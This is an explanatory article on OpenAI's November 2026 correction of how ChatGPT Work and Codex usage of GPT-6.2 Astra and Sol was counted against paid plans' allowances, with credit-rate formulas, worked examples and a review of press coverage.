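# OpenAI's correction of GPT-6.2 usage counting in November 2026

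## GPT-6.2 and the usage limits on paid ChatGPT plans

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI corrected an error in how it counted subscribers' use of two new AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Since the models launched on 17 November, it had deducted too little from the usage allowance of each paid ChatGPT plan. Loupia (2026) reported in *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2* that subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before. Subscription prices did not change, and OpenAI said it would not charge anyone for the difference.

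Much of the press called this a billing error, as in The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026). The wording seems to come from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads ChatGPT and Codex at OpenAI and who, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*, spoke of a "billing mistake". The term is a little misleading, because OpenAI had miscounted use against the plans' included allowances and subscribers' monthly charges stayed the same. The miscount still mattered to subscribers because of how those allowances work.

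### The two models

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the company's new frontier model for customers' hardest projects and Sol as an efficient, versatile model for everyday work. Astra and Sol are product lines, and the number gives the version. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Sol succeeds GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers pay four times as much per unit of text for Astra as for Sol, according to the prices listed in Willison (2026), *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

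ChatGPT now includes Chat for conversation, Work for longer jobs, and Codex for software development, according to Notebookcheck. Work is an agent, meaning a model that carries out a job in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI introduced it on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's release notes say Work can do research, use connected apps and files, and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It can also run jobs on a schedule.

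Both GPT-6.2 models reached Work, Codex and the API on launch day. Developers use the API to build the models into their own programs. They pay for what they use, and this use does not count towards subscription allowances. For Work and Codex, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu (the version for education) as the plans with access. It does not list Business, but Business subscribers had at least Sol by 23 November. *OpenAI Admits GPT-6.2 Billing Error* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sol began to power the Chat tab for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise that day. Eligible Pro, Business and Enterprise plans also offer GPT-6 Pro in Chat, but it runs on the older GPT-6 Astra and has its own message limits.

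The first reviews were mixed. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers praised Astra for spotting problems that other models missed, but complained of unproductive loops, jobs the models gave up on too soon, and summaries that were needlessly hard to follow. Sottiaux replied that OpenAI had changed the models substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed those changes. Unproductive loops also affect usage, because a task draws on the subscriber's allowance whether or not the agent finishes it.

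### What a plan includes

OpenAI measures use in tokens, which are small units of text or other data. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* defines them as the units of information a model processes and generates. The allowance is the amount of use that a subscription includes for a period. Subscribers see the percentage used or remaining on the usage page of their settings. They reach the usage limit when they have used up the allowance.

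How much a user can do with the allowance depends on the plan, model, task and settings. OpenAI states in its guide to Work and Codex that the allowance does not correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks. Work and Codex share one allowance, so a long coding job in Codex leaves less for making a slide deck in Work.

Some plans have both a five-hour and a weekly allowance, and a subscriber can continue only while both have usage left. For example, a Plus subscriber who sends a first message at 9 a.m. and uses up the five-hour allowance by 10:30 has to wait until 2 p.m., however much of the weekly allowance remains. The next five-hour period begins when the subscriber sends another message, whether at 2 p.m. or the following day. A subscriber who has used up the weekly allowance can't continue even after the five hours have passed.

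Paid ChatGPT plans cost from $8 to $500 a month in the US. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* lists the Go and Plus prices, its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists the prices of the three Pro plans, and its plan page lists the Business prices.

| Plan | US price per month | Limits on Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | Work not offered at its July 2026 launch |
| Plus | $20 | Five-hour and weekly |
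| Pro 100 | $100 | Weekly; currently no five-hour limit |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Weekly; currently no five-hour limit |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Weekly; currently no five-hour limit |
| Business Standard | $25 per seat, or $20 with annual billing | Five-hour; a weekly limit may also apply |
| Business Premium | $125 per seat, or $100 with annual billing | No five-hour limit; larger allowance than Standard |
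| Enterprise | By agreement | Monthly, as the workspace sets them |

OpenAI left the Go plan out when it launched Work, but included Go subscribers when it offered a free refill of the allowance to make up for the November error. This suggests that Go subscribers now have some allowance to refill, but it does not establish that they had either GPT-6.2 model during the launch week.

OpenAI has doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500. On Pro 200, where some subscribers had a higher allowance than others, it doubled the lower allowance to match the higher one and dropped a reduction it had announced by email on 29 September. The company does not give any of these allowances in tokens. Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also stopped publishing the multiples, "5x" and "20x", that buyers used to compare the Pro plans. Pro 200 subscribers therefore can't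 tell how much more their plan includes than Pro 100.

Enterprise works differently because the customer is an organisation. According to OpenAI's instructions for administrators, they can set a monthly limit for each user, in credits or dollars depending on the contract. Credits are the unit in which OpenAI sells use beyond an included allowance.

People on the other plans who reach a limit can wait for the allowance to renew, move to a bigger plan or, for eligible features, buy credits. Some will also have a saved reset, which they can use at any time to refill the allowance for free. Once a shared allowance is used up, changing models does not help, so someone who used it all on Astra cannot continue with Sol, although choosing Sol earlier might have made the allowance last longer.

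### Why a fixed price comes with limits

A Plus subscriber pays $20 whether they ask for one short email a month or set an agent to work every day. OpenAI's costs, however, rise with use, since every token takes computing to process. The difference in cost between requests is tolerable in ordinary chat, but agents widen it enormously because a single typed instruction can start hours of work. Willison quotes Theo Browne, an early tester, who asked GPT-6.2 for a new video game level and found it still working two hours later, when it stopped with a question about file names. On long tasks, Browne wrote, the model brings in many subagents, which are further copies of a model that work on parts of the job and also use tokens.

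Willison runs a small test on each new model, asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and the results give some idea of the spread. At API prices, the drawing cost 2.41 cents from GPT-6.2 Sol at the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents from GPT-6.2 Astra at "max", about 37 times as much. At those prices, $20 would pay for roughly 830 of the cheaper drawings or 22 of the more expensive ones. The ratio is only a rough guide, because API prices are what OpenAI charges, not what it spends on computing. A drawing is also a very small job by the standards of Work and Codex.

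OpenAI's estimates for Plus also show that usage varies widely from message to message. They cover the models before GPT-6.2 and give how many messages someone working on their own computer might send in five hours: 5 to 45 with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model. On Astra, a heavy message can therefore use a fifth of the five-hour allowance and a light one a forty-fifth, a ninefold difference. Tasks that run on OpenAI's servers may use more than these figures suggest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that a fixed number of messages is not a reliable measure of the remaining allowance.

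Without a weekly limit, the lightest users would subsidize the heaviest, or OpenAI would have to set everyone's price by what the heaviest consume. The five-hour limit seems meant to stop people from using a week's allowance in one afternoon when many others are doing the same. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit after releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and restored it for Plus in late August 2026. According to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026), the reason was to manage computing resources while keeping weekly usage generous. Subscribers' limits had therefore loosened and tightened within a few months, well before the GPT-6.2 error.

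At about the same time as the correction, OpenAI also began to combine the usage limits for Chat, Work and Codex. Until late November, Chat had limits separate from those of the other two. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* that OpenAI was starting to put all three on one allowance, beginning with a small group of Pro subscribers. By 1 December, TechRadar was reporting that the shared allowance applied to Plus, Pro and Business. Quick replies from the Instant setting do not count towards it. OpenAI expects most people to reach the limit no more often than before, but Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that the company had not disclosed how large the new limits would be.

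This overlap makes complaints from early December hard to interpret. TechRadar cites a Plus subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, and mentions both the corrected count and the shared allowance as background. Either could have contributed, as could a demanding task, so complaints like this cannot show how much the correction alone reduced the usage available to subscribers.

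### The promise at launch

OpenAI had marketed GPT-6.2 to subscribers partly on how much they could do within their plans. Its launch post said that both models, Astra and Sol, need fewer output tokens to reach better results on hard jobs, "so you can get more done within your usage limits." Output tokens, the ones a model produces, count for more than the ones it reads, so a model that reaches the same result with fewer of them should leave more of the allowance for other work. The claim for Sol was more direct. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarised it as saying that users could complete more tasks on the same paid plan.

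OpenAI had claimed that a given allowance would cover more work, not that allowances would be bigger. Most subscribers first saw evidence of this in the percentage on their own usage page. During the launch week, that percentage changed slowly because of both the saving in tokens, whatever its size, and OpenAI's undercounting. Subscribers couldn't separate the two effects from the page alone, and anyone who used it to plan the next week's work was relying on extra usage that OpenAI had never meant to give.

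*OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* (Gupta, 2026) analysed an email with the subject "An update to Codex usage" on 25 November. Sottiaux wrote on X, "The same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance." According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), a Chinese report, Sottiaux maintained that this did not withdraw the promise made in the launch post eight days earlier, and that both models still made an allowance last longer than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had. The two claims are compatible because the launch post compared GPT-6.2 with the models before it, while the 40% and 25% figures compare it with its own first week.

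## How a task is converted into used allowance

For every task in Work or Codex, OpenAI counts three kinds of tokens. Fresh input is what the model reads for the first time, such as the instruction, a file or a search result. Cached input is material the model has recently processed and can reuse. Output is what the model produces, including its reasoning. OpenAI multiplies each count by a rate that depends on the model and deducts the total from the user's allowance.

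OpenAI publishes the full calculation only for credits. The credit rates are the best available guide to how the allowance works, but they may not match it exactly.

### The formula and the GPT-6.2 rates

The formula appears in OpenAI's credit rate card for Business, Enterprise and Edu customers. The rates are in credits per million tokens:

Credits = (fresh input ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (cached input ÷ 1,000,000 × cached input rate) + (output ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate)

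GPT-6.2 Astra uses 200 credits per million tokens of fresh input, 10 per million of cached input and 1,000 per million of output. The corresponding rates for GPT-6.2 Sol are 50, 2.5 and 250. On either model, one output token uses as many credits as five fresh input tokens or a hundred cached input tokens.

Suppose a subscriber asks Codex to find and fix a bug in a large program. The model reads 200,000 new tokens of code and error messages, reuses 2 million tokens of cached input, and produces 30,000 tokens of output.

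| | Tokens | Credits on Astra | Credits on Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 200,000 | 40 | 10 |
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | 20 | 5 |
| Output | 30,000 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Total | 2,230,000 | 90 | 22.5 |

Agents quickly build up two million tokens of cached input because they work in steps, and at each step the model rereads most of what came before, including the files it opened and its own earlier actions. Twenty steps with 100,000 tokens of history each would reach that total. In this example, cached input makes up about 90% of the tokens but only 22% of the credits on Astra. If all of it counted as fresh input, the task would use 470 credits instead of 90.

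As with API prices, Astra costs four times as much as Sol for the same token counts, but the two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job. A small group of Enterprise customers still pays by an older method, based on average credits per message. OpenAI puts those averages at about 9 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4 for GPT-6.2 Sol, a little over twice as much for Astra. Astra may use fewer tokens for a typical message, or customers may be giving the two models different work.

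The example is a fairly big task, since OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task on GPT-6.2 Sol uses between 2 and 15 credits. Enterprise customers with dollar contracts would pay $3.60 for the example on Astra and $0.90 on Sol, at the rates in OpenAI's separate dollar rate card. Those rates work out to 4 cents per credit, but individual subscribers may pay a different price.

Plus and Pro have their own list of token rates, in the same three categories. For the older GPT-6 Astra in Excel and PowerPoint, the personal and business rates are identical. The GPT-6.2 rates probably match too.

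### What the count includes

Automated jobs, code review and work that one agent hands to another all count toward the allowance. The ChatGPT tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint also count on plans where they share the Work and Codex allowance. Some partner companies' tools can draw on a subscriber's plan too, but only if the subscriber turns this on.

OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* exempts auto-review's safety checks from the usage limits. In these checks, a separate reviewer examines actions that Codex would otherwise stop and ask permission for. Storing material in the cache also uses no allowance, but reading it back does.

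On its dollar rate card, OpenAI doubles the input rates and raises the output rate by half once a request passes 272,000 input tokens. It waives these increases for people who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, so a large codebase uses more tokens but at the same rate per token.

### Credits and the included allowance

OpenAI uses up a customer's included allowance before drawing on credits. It calls this a "decision waterfall". For each request, its system determines how much the customer may use and which source should supply it. The customer stays in the same window throughout.

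If the account holds credits and the subscriber keeps working after the allowance runs out, OpenAI can deduct them automatically. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* warns that telling the agent to ask before using credits does not create an approval step. If the subscriber has no credits, Codex may still finish a turn that was already under way when it reached the limit, subject to fair-use rules.

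A subscriber can work out how many credits a task uses from its token counts, but not what percentage of the allowance it should use, because OpenAI does not publish the size of the allowance. The example task on Astra would use 9% of a weekly allowance if the allowance were worth 1,000 credits, and 3% if it were worth 3,000. Both sizes are invented for illustration.

This also assumes that OpenAI deducts allowance in the same proportions as credits, which it has not confirmed. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* gives some reason to think the proportions are close, since it said that faster settings consume more credits and "so they also use included limits faster". The message estimates for Plus only partly fit. The estimate for GPT-6 Luna is roughly 20 times that for GPT-6.1 Sol, in line with the difference in their credit rates for fresh input and output. But the estimate for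 GPT-6 Astra is about a third of that for GPT-6.1 Sol, although Astra's credit rates are at least five times as high. Differences in tokens per message could explain the gap.

OpenAI can set credit rates and allowance deductions separately. A promotion on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied to purchased credits but left the five-hour and weekly limits unchanged. For models before GPT-6.2, OpenAI also set higher multipliers for the faster modes on the allowance than on credits. Credit rates are probably a fair guide to which tasks use more of the allowance, but too imprecise to check a deduction to the nearest percentage point.

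### Reasoning effort and extra agents

Reasoning effort controls how much thinking the model does on a task. Raising it doesn't change the rate per token, but the model usually produces more tokens, and these are charged at the output rate, which is the highest. If higher effort doubled the output in the example from 30,000 to 60,000 tokens, the task would use 120 credits on Astra instead of 90. The increase could be larger if the extra thinking led the model to open more files or take more steps.

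More effort does not always give a better result. In its advice on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI noted that Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort, and suggested that people happy with Sol at high try Astra at low or medium. At GPT-6.2 credit rates, switching would save allowance only if Astra did the job with less than a quarter of the tokens Sol uses, in the same mix of token types.

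The Ultra setting uses maximum reasoning and may start additional agents for eligible users. OpenAI has no separate rate for Ultra and counts every agent's tokens. Suppose the main agent in the example started two others on Astra, each of which read 100,000 fresh tokens, reused 500,000 cached ones and produced 10,000. Each would add 35 credits, raising the total from 90 to 160. Some of the added usage could be duplicated reading, since agents working on the same program may need the same files.

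### Fast and Ultrafast

Fast and Ultrafast give quicker responses from the same model, and OpenAI deducts a multiple of the standard amount for the extra speed.

| Mode | Multiplier on credits for GPT-6.2 | Multiplier on the included allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2× | 2.5×, as stated in October 2026 before GPT-6.2 |
| Ultrafast | 3× through 28 February 2027, then 6× | 8×, as stated for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |

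If it ran on credits, the example task on Astra would use 180 in Fast mode. In Ultrafast mode, it would use 270 during the promotion and 540 from 1 March 2027.

The allowance figures are less certain for GPT-6.2. The 2.5× for Fast comes from a late-October version of OpenAI's dollar rate card, which also gave 8× for Ultrafast on the two older models. By late November OpenAI had added GPT-6.2 to the card and removed the sentence with both figures. Its guide to Work and Codex still gives 8× for Ultrafast on the older models, but neither of its November rate cards gives an allowance multiplier for GPT-6.2. The 2.5× and 8× figures are therefore estimates for the new models.

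As a temporary exception, Business Standard and Premium seats can use Fast mode on supported models at the standard rate through 31 December 2026, whether the usage comes from the allowance or from credits. From January, the same work in Fast mode will use more of the allowance or more credits, unless OpenAI extends the offer.

Far fewer people have Ultrafast. OpenAI offers it in Work and Codex on Pro 500 and on eligible Enterprise and Edu plans. Pro 200 includes it only for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex. On Pro 500, Ultrafast uses the plan's allowance before any purchased credits. If the 8× multiplier also applies to GPT-6.2, a subscriber who used only Ultrafast would get an eighth as much work from the plan. Purchased credits currently have a lower multiplier of 3×, but subscribers cannot choose to spend them first.

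### How the five-hour and weekly limits run together

On plans with both limits, each task counts towards both, and the percentages differ because the two allowances are different sizes. If a task used 20% of the five-hour allowance and 4% of the weekly one, the weekly allowance would be five times as large, and five fully used five-hour periods would exhaust it. These figures are also invented, because OpenAI does not publish the ratio.

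A week contains 33 complete five-hour periods. If the weekly allowance covered only a few of them at full use, as in this example, a heavy user would reach the weekly limit within a day or two. A lighter user might never reach the weekly limit but still reach the five-hour limit during one intensive afternoon.

Business Premium seats, which have only the weekly limit, include five times the usage of a Standard seat, according to OpenAI.

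### Why Chat had its own count

In Chat, OpenAI has mostly counted messages. For example, Business customers paying by credit spend 10 credits on each GPT-6.2 Sol message at medium, high or extra high effort, however long the answer. The separate Pro option has also been limited by message, to 15 a month on a Business Standard seat and 50 a week on a Premium seat.

OpenAI says it uses tokens in Work and Codex because they tie the charge directly to what the model does. This matters more for agents, because their tasks vary so much in length. Codex used average prices per message until OpenAI began moving it to token rates on 2 April 2026.

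Counting by message is simple for the customer, but the flat 10 credits poorly reflects how many tokens an individual request uses. At GPT-6.2 Sol's token rates, a short question with 3,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 of output would use 0.4 credits, while a request with 150,000 tokens of documents and 20,000 of output would use 12.5. Counting by token would therefore favour people who ask short questions over people who upload long reports.

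For enterprise customers with dollar contracts, OpenAI already charges for Chat by the token, at the same GPT-6.2 Sol rates as in Work and Codex. It says it does this to standardize pricing across its products.

### The shared limit announced for December 2026

Starting in December, OpenAI will also measure Chat use in tokens for Plus, Pro and Business, as part of the shared allowance it began testing in November. The announcement does not include Go, Enterprise or Edu.

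The change follows from OpenAI's plan to merge the Chat and Work tabs, which it announced by email in early November. The test began on 24 November, according to KIberblick's *ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit* (2026). Codex keeps its own area in the desktop app.

Some subscribers objected on social media and OpenAI's forum that they might get less use of the advanced reasoning models for the same price. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that a few heavy users could run out sooner than before, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式 两者共享使用额度* (2026). Subscribers who rely on both Chat and Codex are probably the most affected. As Keverenge pointed out, they could previously use up the Codex allowance working on an app, then turn to a reasoning model in Chat for the remaining problems. Once the shared allowance runs out, only Instant remains available without credits or a reset.

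ChatGPT can add reasoning automatically while a user has Instant selected, and OpenAI warned in its guide for Business customers that this may use their reasoning allowance. In December, OpenAI announced that "Instant chat" is exempt, but it did not specify whether this includes chats where ChatGPT adds reasoning automatically.

How much anyone gains or loses will depend mainly on the undisclosed size of the shared allowance. If it equals the old Chat and Work allowances combined, a subscriber who used to leave half the Chat allowance unused could use that half for coding. If it is no larger than the old Work and Codex allowance, every reasoning message in Chat will leave less for agents.

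The extent of the rollout is also unclear. On 27 November, Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* described the change as a test with selected Pro subscribers. TechRadar treated it as in force on all three plans by 1 December. *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits* (Faisal, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was widening the rollout from December, but described the change as a merger of Work and Codex, which already shared an allowance. According to OpenAI's guide to Work and Codex, Chat still had separate limits on 5 December, although the company may not have updated the guide. OpenAI has given no exact date for the wider release, so in early December two people on the same plan may have had their Chat use counted differently.

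## What was undercounted and how OpenAI corrected it

Eight days after the launch on 17 November, OpenAI emailed subscribers about the undercounting but gave no figures. About a day later, Thibault Sottiaux gave the percentages in a post on X and described the error in broader terms.

### The email and the post

The email, with the subject line "An update to Codex usage", arrived at around 3 a.m. UTC on Wednesday 25 November (7 p.m. on Tuesday in California). As Gupta reported, OpenAI wrote that some Astra and Sol requests in Codex had "used less of your allowance than intended, including in Ultrafast mode". It said subscribers might therefore notice that they reached their limits sooner, but the subscription price would not change. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, shared the email on X.

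By then OpenAI had already fixed the count. For most of 25 November, subscribers knew their allowances would run out sooner, but not how much sooner. When Gupta last updated the article, at 14:21 UTC, OpenAI still had not published the size of the correction, the date the error began or the plans it affected.

Sottiaux posted the figures that evening, Pacific time. It was already 26 November in UTC, so some outlets date the post a day later. Faisal, writing for a Pakistani site, dated it "Wednesday, November 26", but the 26th was a Thursday. The article seems to combine the Californian weekday with the Pakistani date.

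By late morning UTC on 26 November, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026) had reported the percentages and quoted Sottiaux's "We've fixed this now". Press accounts of the post do not mention a second email, so subscribers who neither follow Sottiaux nor read technology news may have seen only the version without numbers.

| | Email, 25 November (UTC) | Post on X, 25 November (Pacific time) |
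|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI undercounted | "Some" Codex requests on Astra and Sol, including in Ultrafast mode | Astra and Sol use by most users |
| Effect on limits | Reached sooner, no figure | Reached 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol than the week before |
| Use before the fix | Left open | No retroactive charge |
| Other models | Named only Astra and Sol | Not affected |

"Some requests" and "most users" would both be accurate if, for example, OpenAI had undercounted one request in three for nine subscribers in ten. But a subscriber who read only the email could easily have thought the error was narrow, especially since OpenAI singled out Ultrafast, which few people have. If the error affected most users, it must have extended well beyond Ultrafast.

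The email also mentioned only Codex, but Faisal applies the correction to Work as well, which makes sense because the two share an allowance. When OpenAI fixed the count, Sol had powered the Chat tab for only two days, and most subscribers' Chat use still had separate limits. According to Faisal, OpenAI said casual chat users should not notice much difference.

Gupta had listed as an open question whether OpenAI would go back and charge for use it had missed. Sottiaux ruled this out, though reports of his promise differ slightly. 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2额度突然不耐用了？* (2026), relaying a report by The Decoder, describes a promise not to collect the difference in fees. 杨's *OpenAI 计费出错，Astra 消耗速度加快 40%、Sol 加快 25%* (2026) describes a promise not to collect the difference in allowance. The second description fits a fixed-price plan better, since a subscriber who stayed within the allowance never owed a fee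 for that use. If OpenAI kept the promise in this form, nobody's remaining percentage should have dropped suddenly when the fix took effect, and only work done afterward would use up more of the allowance.

As reported in the press, neither statement covers purchased credits. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI*, notes that API prices did not change, but the API is separate from subscriptions. OpenAI can set credit rates separately from allowance deductions, so it may have charged the correct number of credits throughout, but people who bought credits in launch week can't confirm this from the two statements.

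### What 40% and 25% faster mean

A subscriber who reaches the limit 40% faster uses up the allowance at 1.4 times the earlier rate, so it covers 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%, of the work it covered before. On Astra, an allowance that was enough for 14 equal tasks in launch week is now enough for 10. On Sol, the allowance covers 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the earlier work, so ten tasks become eight.

In launch week, OpenAI deducted about 71 units for every 100 units of Astra use it meant to deduct, and 80 for every 100 units of Sol use. Subscribers therefore got 40% more work out of their allowance than OpenAI intended on Astra, and 25% more on Sol. Going from 10 tasks to 14 is a 40% rise, but going from 14 back to 10 is a 29% fall, because the fall is measured against the larger number.

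At a steady pace of work, a weekly allowance that lasted exactly seven days in launch week now lasts five days on Astra and 5.6 on Sol. The five-hour allowance shrinks in the same proportion, but the wait afterwards can grow by a larger proportion. For example, a Plus subscriber who could work on Astra for three and a half hours before reaching the limit can now work for two and a half, and the wait until the next five-hour period rises from one and a half hours to two and a half.

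Subscribers who used only part of their allowance may not reach the limit. The next table shows how much of the weekly allowance the same work would use after the correction if it all ran on one model.

| Used in launch week | Same work on Astra now | Same work on Sol now |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 50% |
| 60% | 84% | 75% |
| 70% | 98% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 112% | 100% |
| 100% | 140% | 125% |

Someone who used only Astra in launch week can do the same amount of work in a week after the correction if they used no more than about 71% of their allowance then. For Sol, the threshold is 80%. Below those levels, the correction reduces the allowance left at the end of the week, which matters only to subscribers who would have used it.

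### Why this is not a 40% cut

Some coverage treated "40% faster" as "40% less". The URL of Loupia's article includes a French phrase meaning "your limits will fall by 40", possibly left over from an earlier headline, but Loupia wrote in the article's description that the allowance would run out 40% faster. Schock also gave both versions. In the text, which the site produced with AI tools, users reach their limits 40% and 25% faster, but in the page description the allowance lasts 40% and 25% less long.

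An Astra allowance that drains 40% faster covers 71% of the earlier work, so seven days of steady use becomes five. If the allowance lasted 40% less time, it would cover only 60% of that work, or 4.2 days of use, and would have to drain 67% faster. A Sol allowance that drains 25% faster covers 80% of the earlier work. If it lasted 25% less time, it would cover 75% and would have to drain 33% faster.

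Sottiaux did not publish a calculation, but "reach your limits 40% faster" is better read as a 40% higher rate of use, or 1.4 times the original rate, because Sottiaux was explaining that the same work would use more of the allowance. In everyday speech, the phrase could just about mean "in 40% less time". 杨 also understood it as a rate and wrote that consumption speeds up by 40%. According to The News International, Barlow pointed out that reaching limits 40% faster isn't the same as a 40% cut.

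### Subscribers who use both models

Many subscribers use Astra for some jobs and Sol for others, so neither percentage applies to their total usage. To estimate how much usage a week like launch week would count as now, they can multiply their Astra usage from that week by 1.4 and their Sol usage by 1.25, and leave their usage of other models unchanged.

A subscriber who used 60% of the weekly allowance on Astra in launch week and 20% on Sol would have had 20% left. After the correction, the same Astra work would use 84% and the Sol work 25%, for a total of 109%. The allowance would be used up about 36% faster than before (109 ÷ 80). With use spread evenly over the week, the subscriber would run out about 14 hours before the week ended.

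They could avoid this by doing about 8% less of everything, or about 11% less on Astra alone. Moving some work from Astra to Sol would also help. If the allowance follows the credit rates, the same tokens use a quarter as much of it on Sol. Moving 12 of the 84 Astra points, a seventh of the Astra work, would then add only 3 points of Sol use and save a net 9 points, which is the amount needed. The saving would be smaller if the work took more tokens on Sol or had to be redone.

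The effect is even smaller for subscribers who also use other models. If the same subscriber had spent 30 points on Astra, 10 on Sol and 40 on an older model, that week's work would now use 94.5 points instead of 80. The subscriber would use up the limit 18% faster, but the week's work would still fit within it.

### Why one subscriber's change may differ from the average

OpenAI did not say whether 40% and 25% are averages over all use, typical values or something else. If they are averages, the effect on individual users could vary widely, because according to OpenAI the error affected only some requests and most but not all users.

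An average of 40% is compatible with large differences between subscribers. Across all Astra use, launch-week deductions would have been about 29% lower than intended. If the error affected only half of that use, measured by intended deductions, that half must have been counted at just 43% of the intended rate. At the extremes, a subscriber whose requests all fell in that half would now use up the allowance 2.3 times as fast, while one whose requests all fell in the other half would see no change.

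The published averages set a minimum for how much use was undercounted. Even if OpenAI had deducted nothing for the undercounted requests, they would have to account for at least 29% of Astra use and 20% of Sol use. They could still be a small minority of requests, because some requests use far more of the allowance than others. If one request in twenty ran in Ultrafast mode at eight times the standard deduction, and the requests were otherwise alike, Ultrafast would make up about 30% of all use. The 8× multiplier comes from the models before GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has not said whether it undercounted Ultrafast requests by the same proportion as standard ones.

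The correction's effect also depended on when a subscriber's week began. Gupta describes a British subscriber who had paid £500 for a Pro plan out of a donation, in order to run Astra at high reasoning effort. The email arrived four days before the plan's weekly allowance renewed, and the subscriber now expected to get much less out of it, most likely on Sol. Gupta does not report how much of the allowance was left, but suppose three days of steady Astra work had used 42%. At that rate, the subscriber would have used 98% by the end of the week. After the correction, if the average increase applied, the same work would use 19.6 percentage points a day instead of 14, and the allowance would run out about a day early. A subscriber whose week began on the day of the fix would run out after about five days, because all of their work would count at the higher rate.

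For some Business subscribers, the same work may even use less of their allowance now than it did in launch week. According to 杨, Sottiaux said in the same announcement that they could use Fast mode at the standard rate until 31 December. If Fast work on Astra was meant to use 2.5 times the standard allowance in launch week, as on earlier models, the undercounting would have reduced this to about 1.8 times. The same work at the standard rate would now use 44% less. This would help only people who were already using Fast mode at the higher rate in launch week.

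Harder tasks would also change a subscriber's usage from one week to the next. Just before the correction, Chat use also began to count towards the same total for the few Pro subscribers testing the shared allowance.

### What OpenAI has not explained

OpenAI has not said what went wrong or how many people it affected, as Schock noted. Stegmüller's headline in *KI-Abos* describes the company as correcting the limits and remaining opaque ("bleibt intransparent"). Reporters differ on whether the error began at the launch or during the launch week, and OpenAI has not given an exact time.

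杨 and The News International both write that OpenAI had wrongly discounted most subscribers' usage, which is a faint clue to the cause. If that is literally what happened, OpenAI's system probably counted the tokens correctly but applied too low a rate. A flat 20% discount on Sol would produce exactly the 25% Sottiaux announced. The Astra figure matches less closely, since a 30% discount would produce 43% and a 25% discount 33%. Sottiaux may have rounded it, or it may be an average over requests with different discounts. OpenAI has not confirmed any of this.

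OpenAI has disclosed more about other billing and usage-limit faults. After some API requests failed on 26 February 2025, it said the failures occurred between roughly 3 and 5 p.m. Pacific and traced them to a script for moving accounts. Staff had written the script for a limited group of customers, but it switched a larger group from paying afterwards to paying in advance. When Codex users complained in June 2026 that their limits were running down too fast, OpenAI attributed some of the reports to its fraud-prevention systems, which had wrongly restricted certain accounts.

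The comparison is not entirely fair, because both of those faults stopped customers from working, and OpenAI explained them on its status page, where it routinely reports outages. The November 2026 error did not interrupt anyone's service while it lasted. Still, subscribers would have learned more from a cause and a range than from two percentages, particularly if their own usage did not match those percentages.

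### Metering error and billing error

A metering error is a mistake in measuring how much a customer has used, or in how much of an allowance that use takes up. A billing error is a mistake in how much money the customer owes. OpenAI describes its usage limits, real-time usage tracking and credit balances as parts of one system, which helps explain why people at the company might call a fault anywhere in it a billing mistake. OpenAI has also called the system "provably correct", but a proof that it adds up deductions properly would not prevent a wrong result if it applied the wrong rate.

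GPT-6.2 subscribers paid their usual price and received more use than OpenAI had intended, so OpenAI had no overpayment to refund. An earlier billing error did cost customers money. On 1 July 2025, OpenAI made duplicate deductions from some API accounts, including prepaid ones, according to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), which reproduces the company's notice. Some balances went negative, and OpenAI's servers began to refuse requests.

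German has separate words for billing and for counting usage, but the German coverage shows how easily the two are confused. The title of heise online's *OpenAI korrigiert Abrechnungsfehler* (2026) refers to a billing error, but its summary explains that OpenAI had counted too little use against the allowance. Stegmüller wrote instead of an error in "Anrechnung", the counting of something towards a total, which is more accurate.

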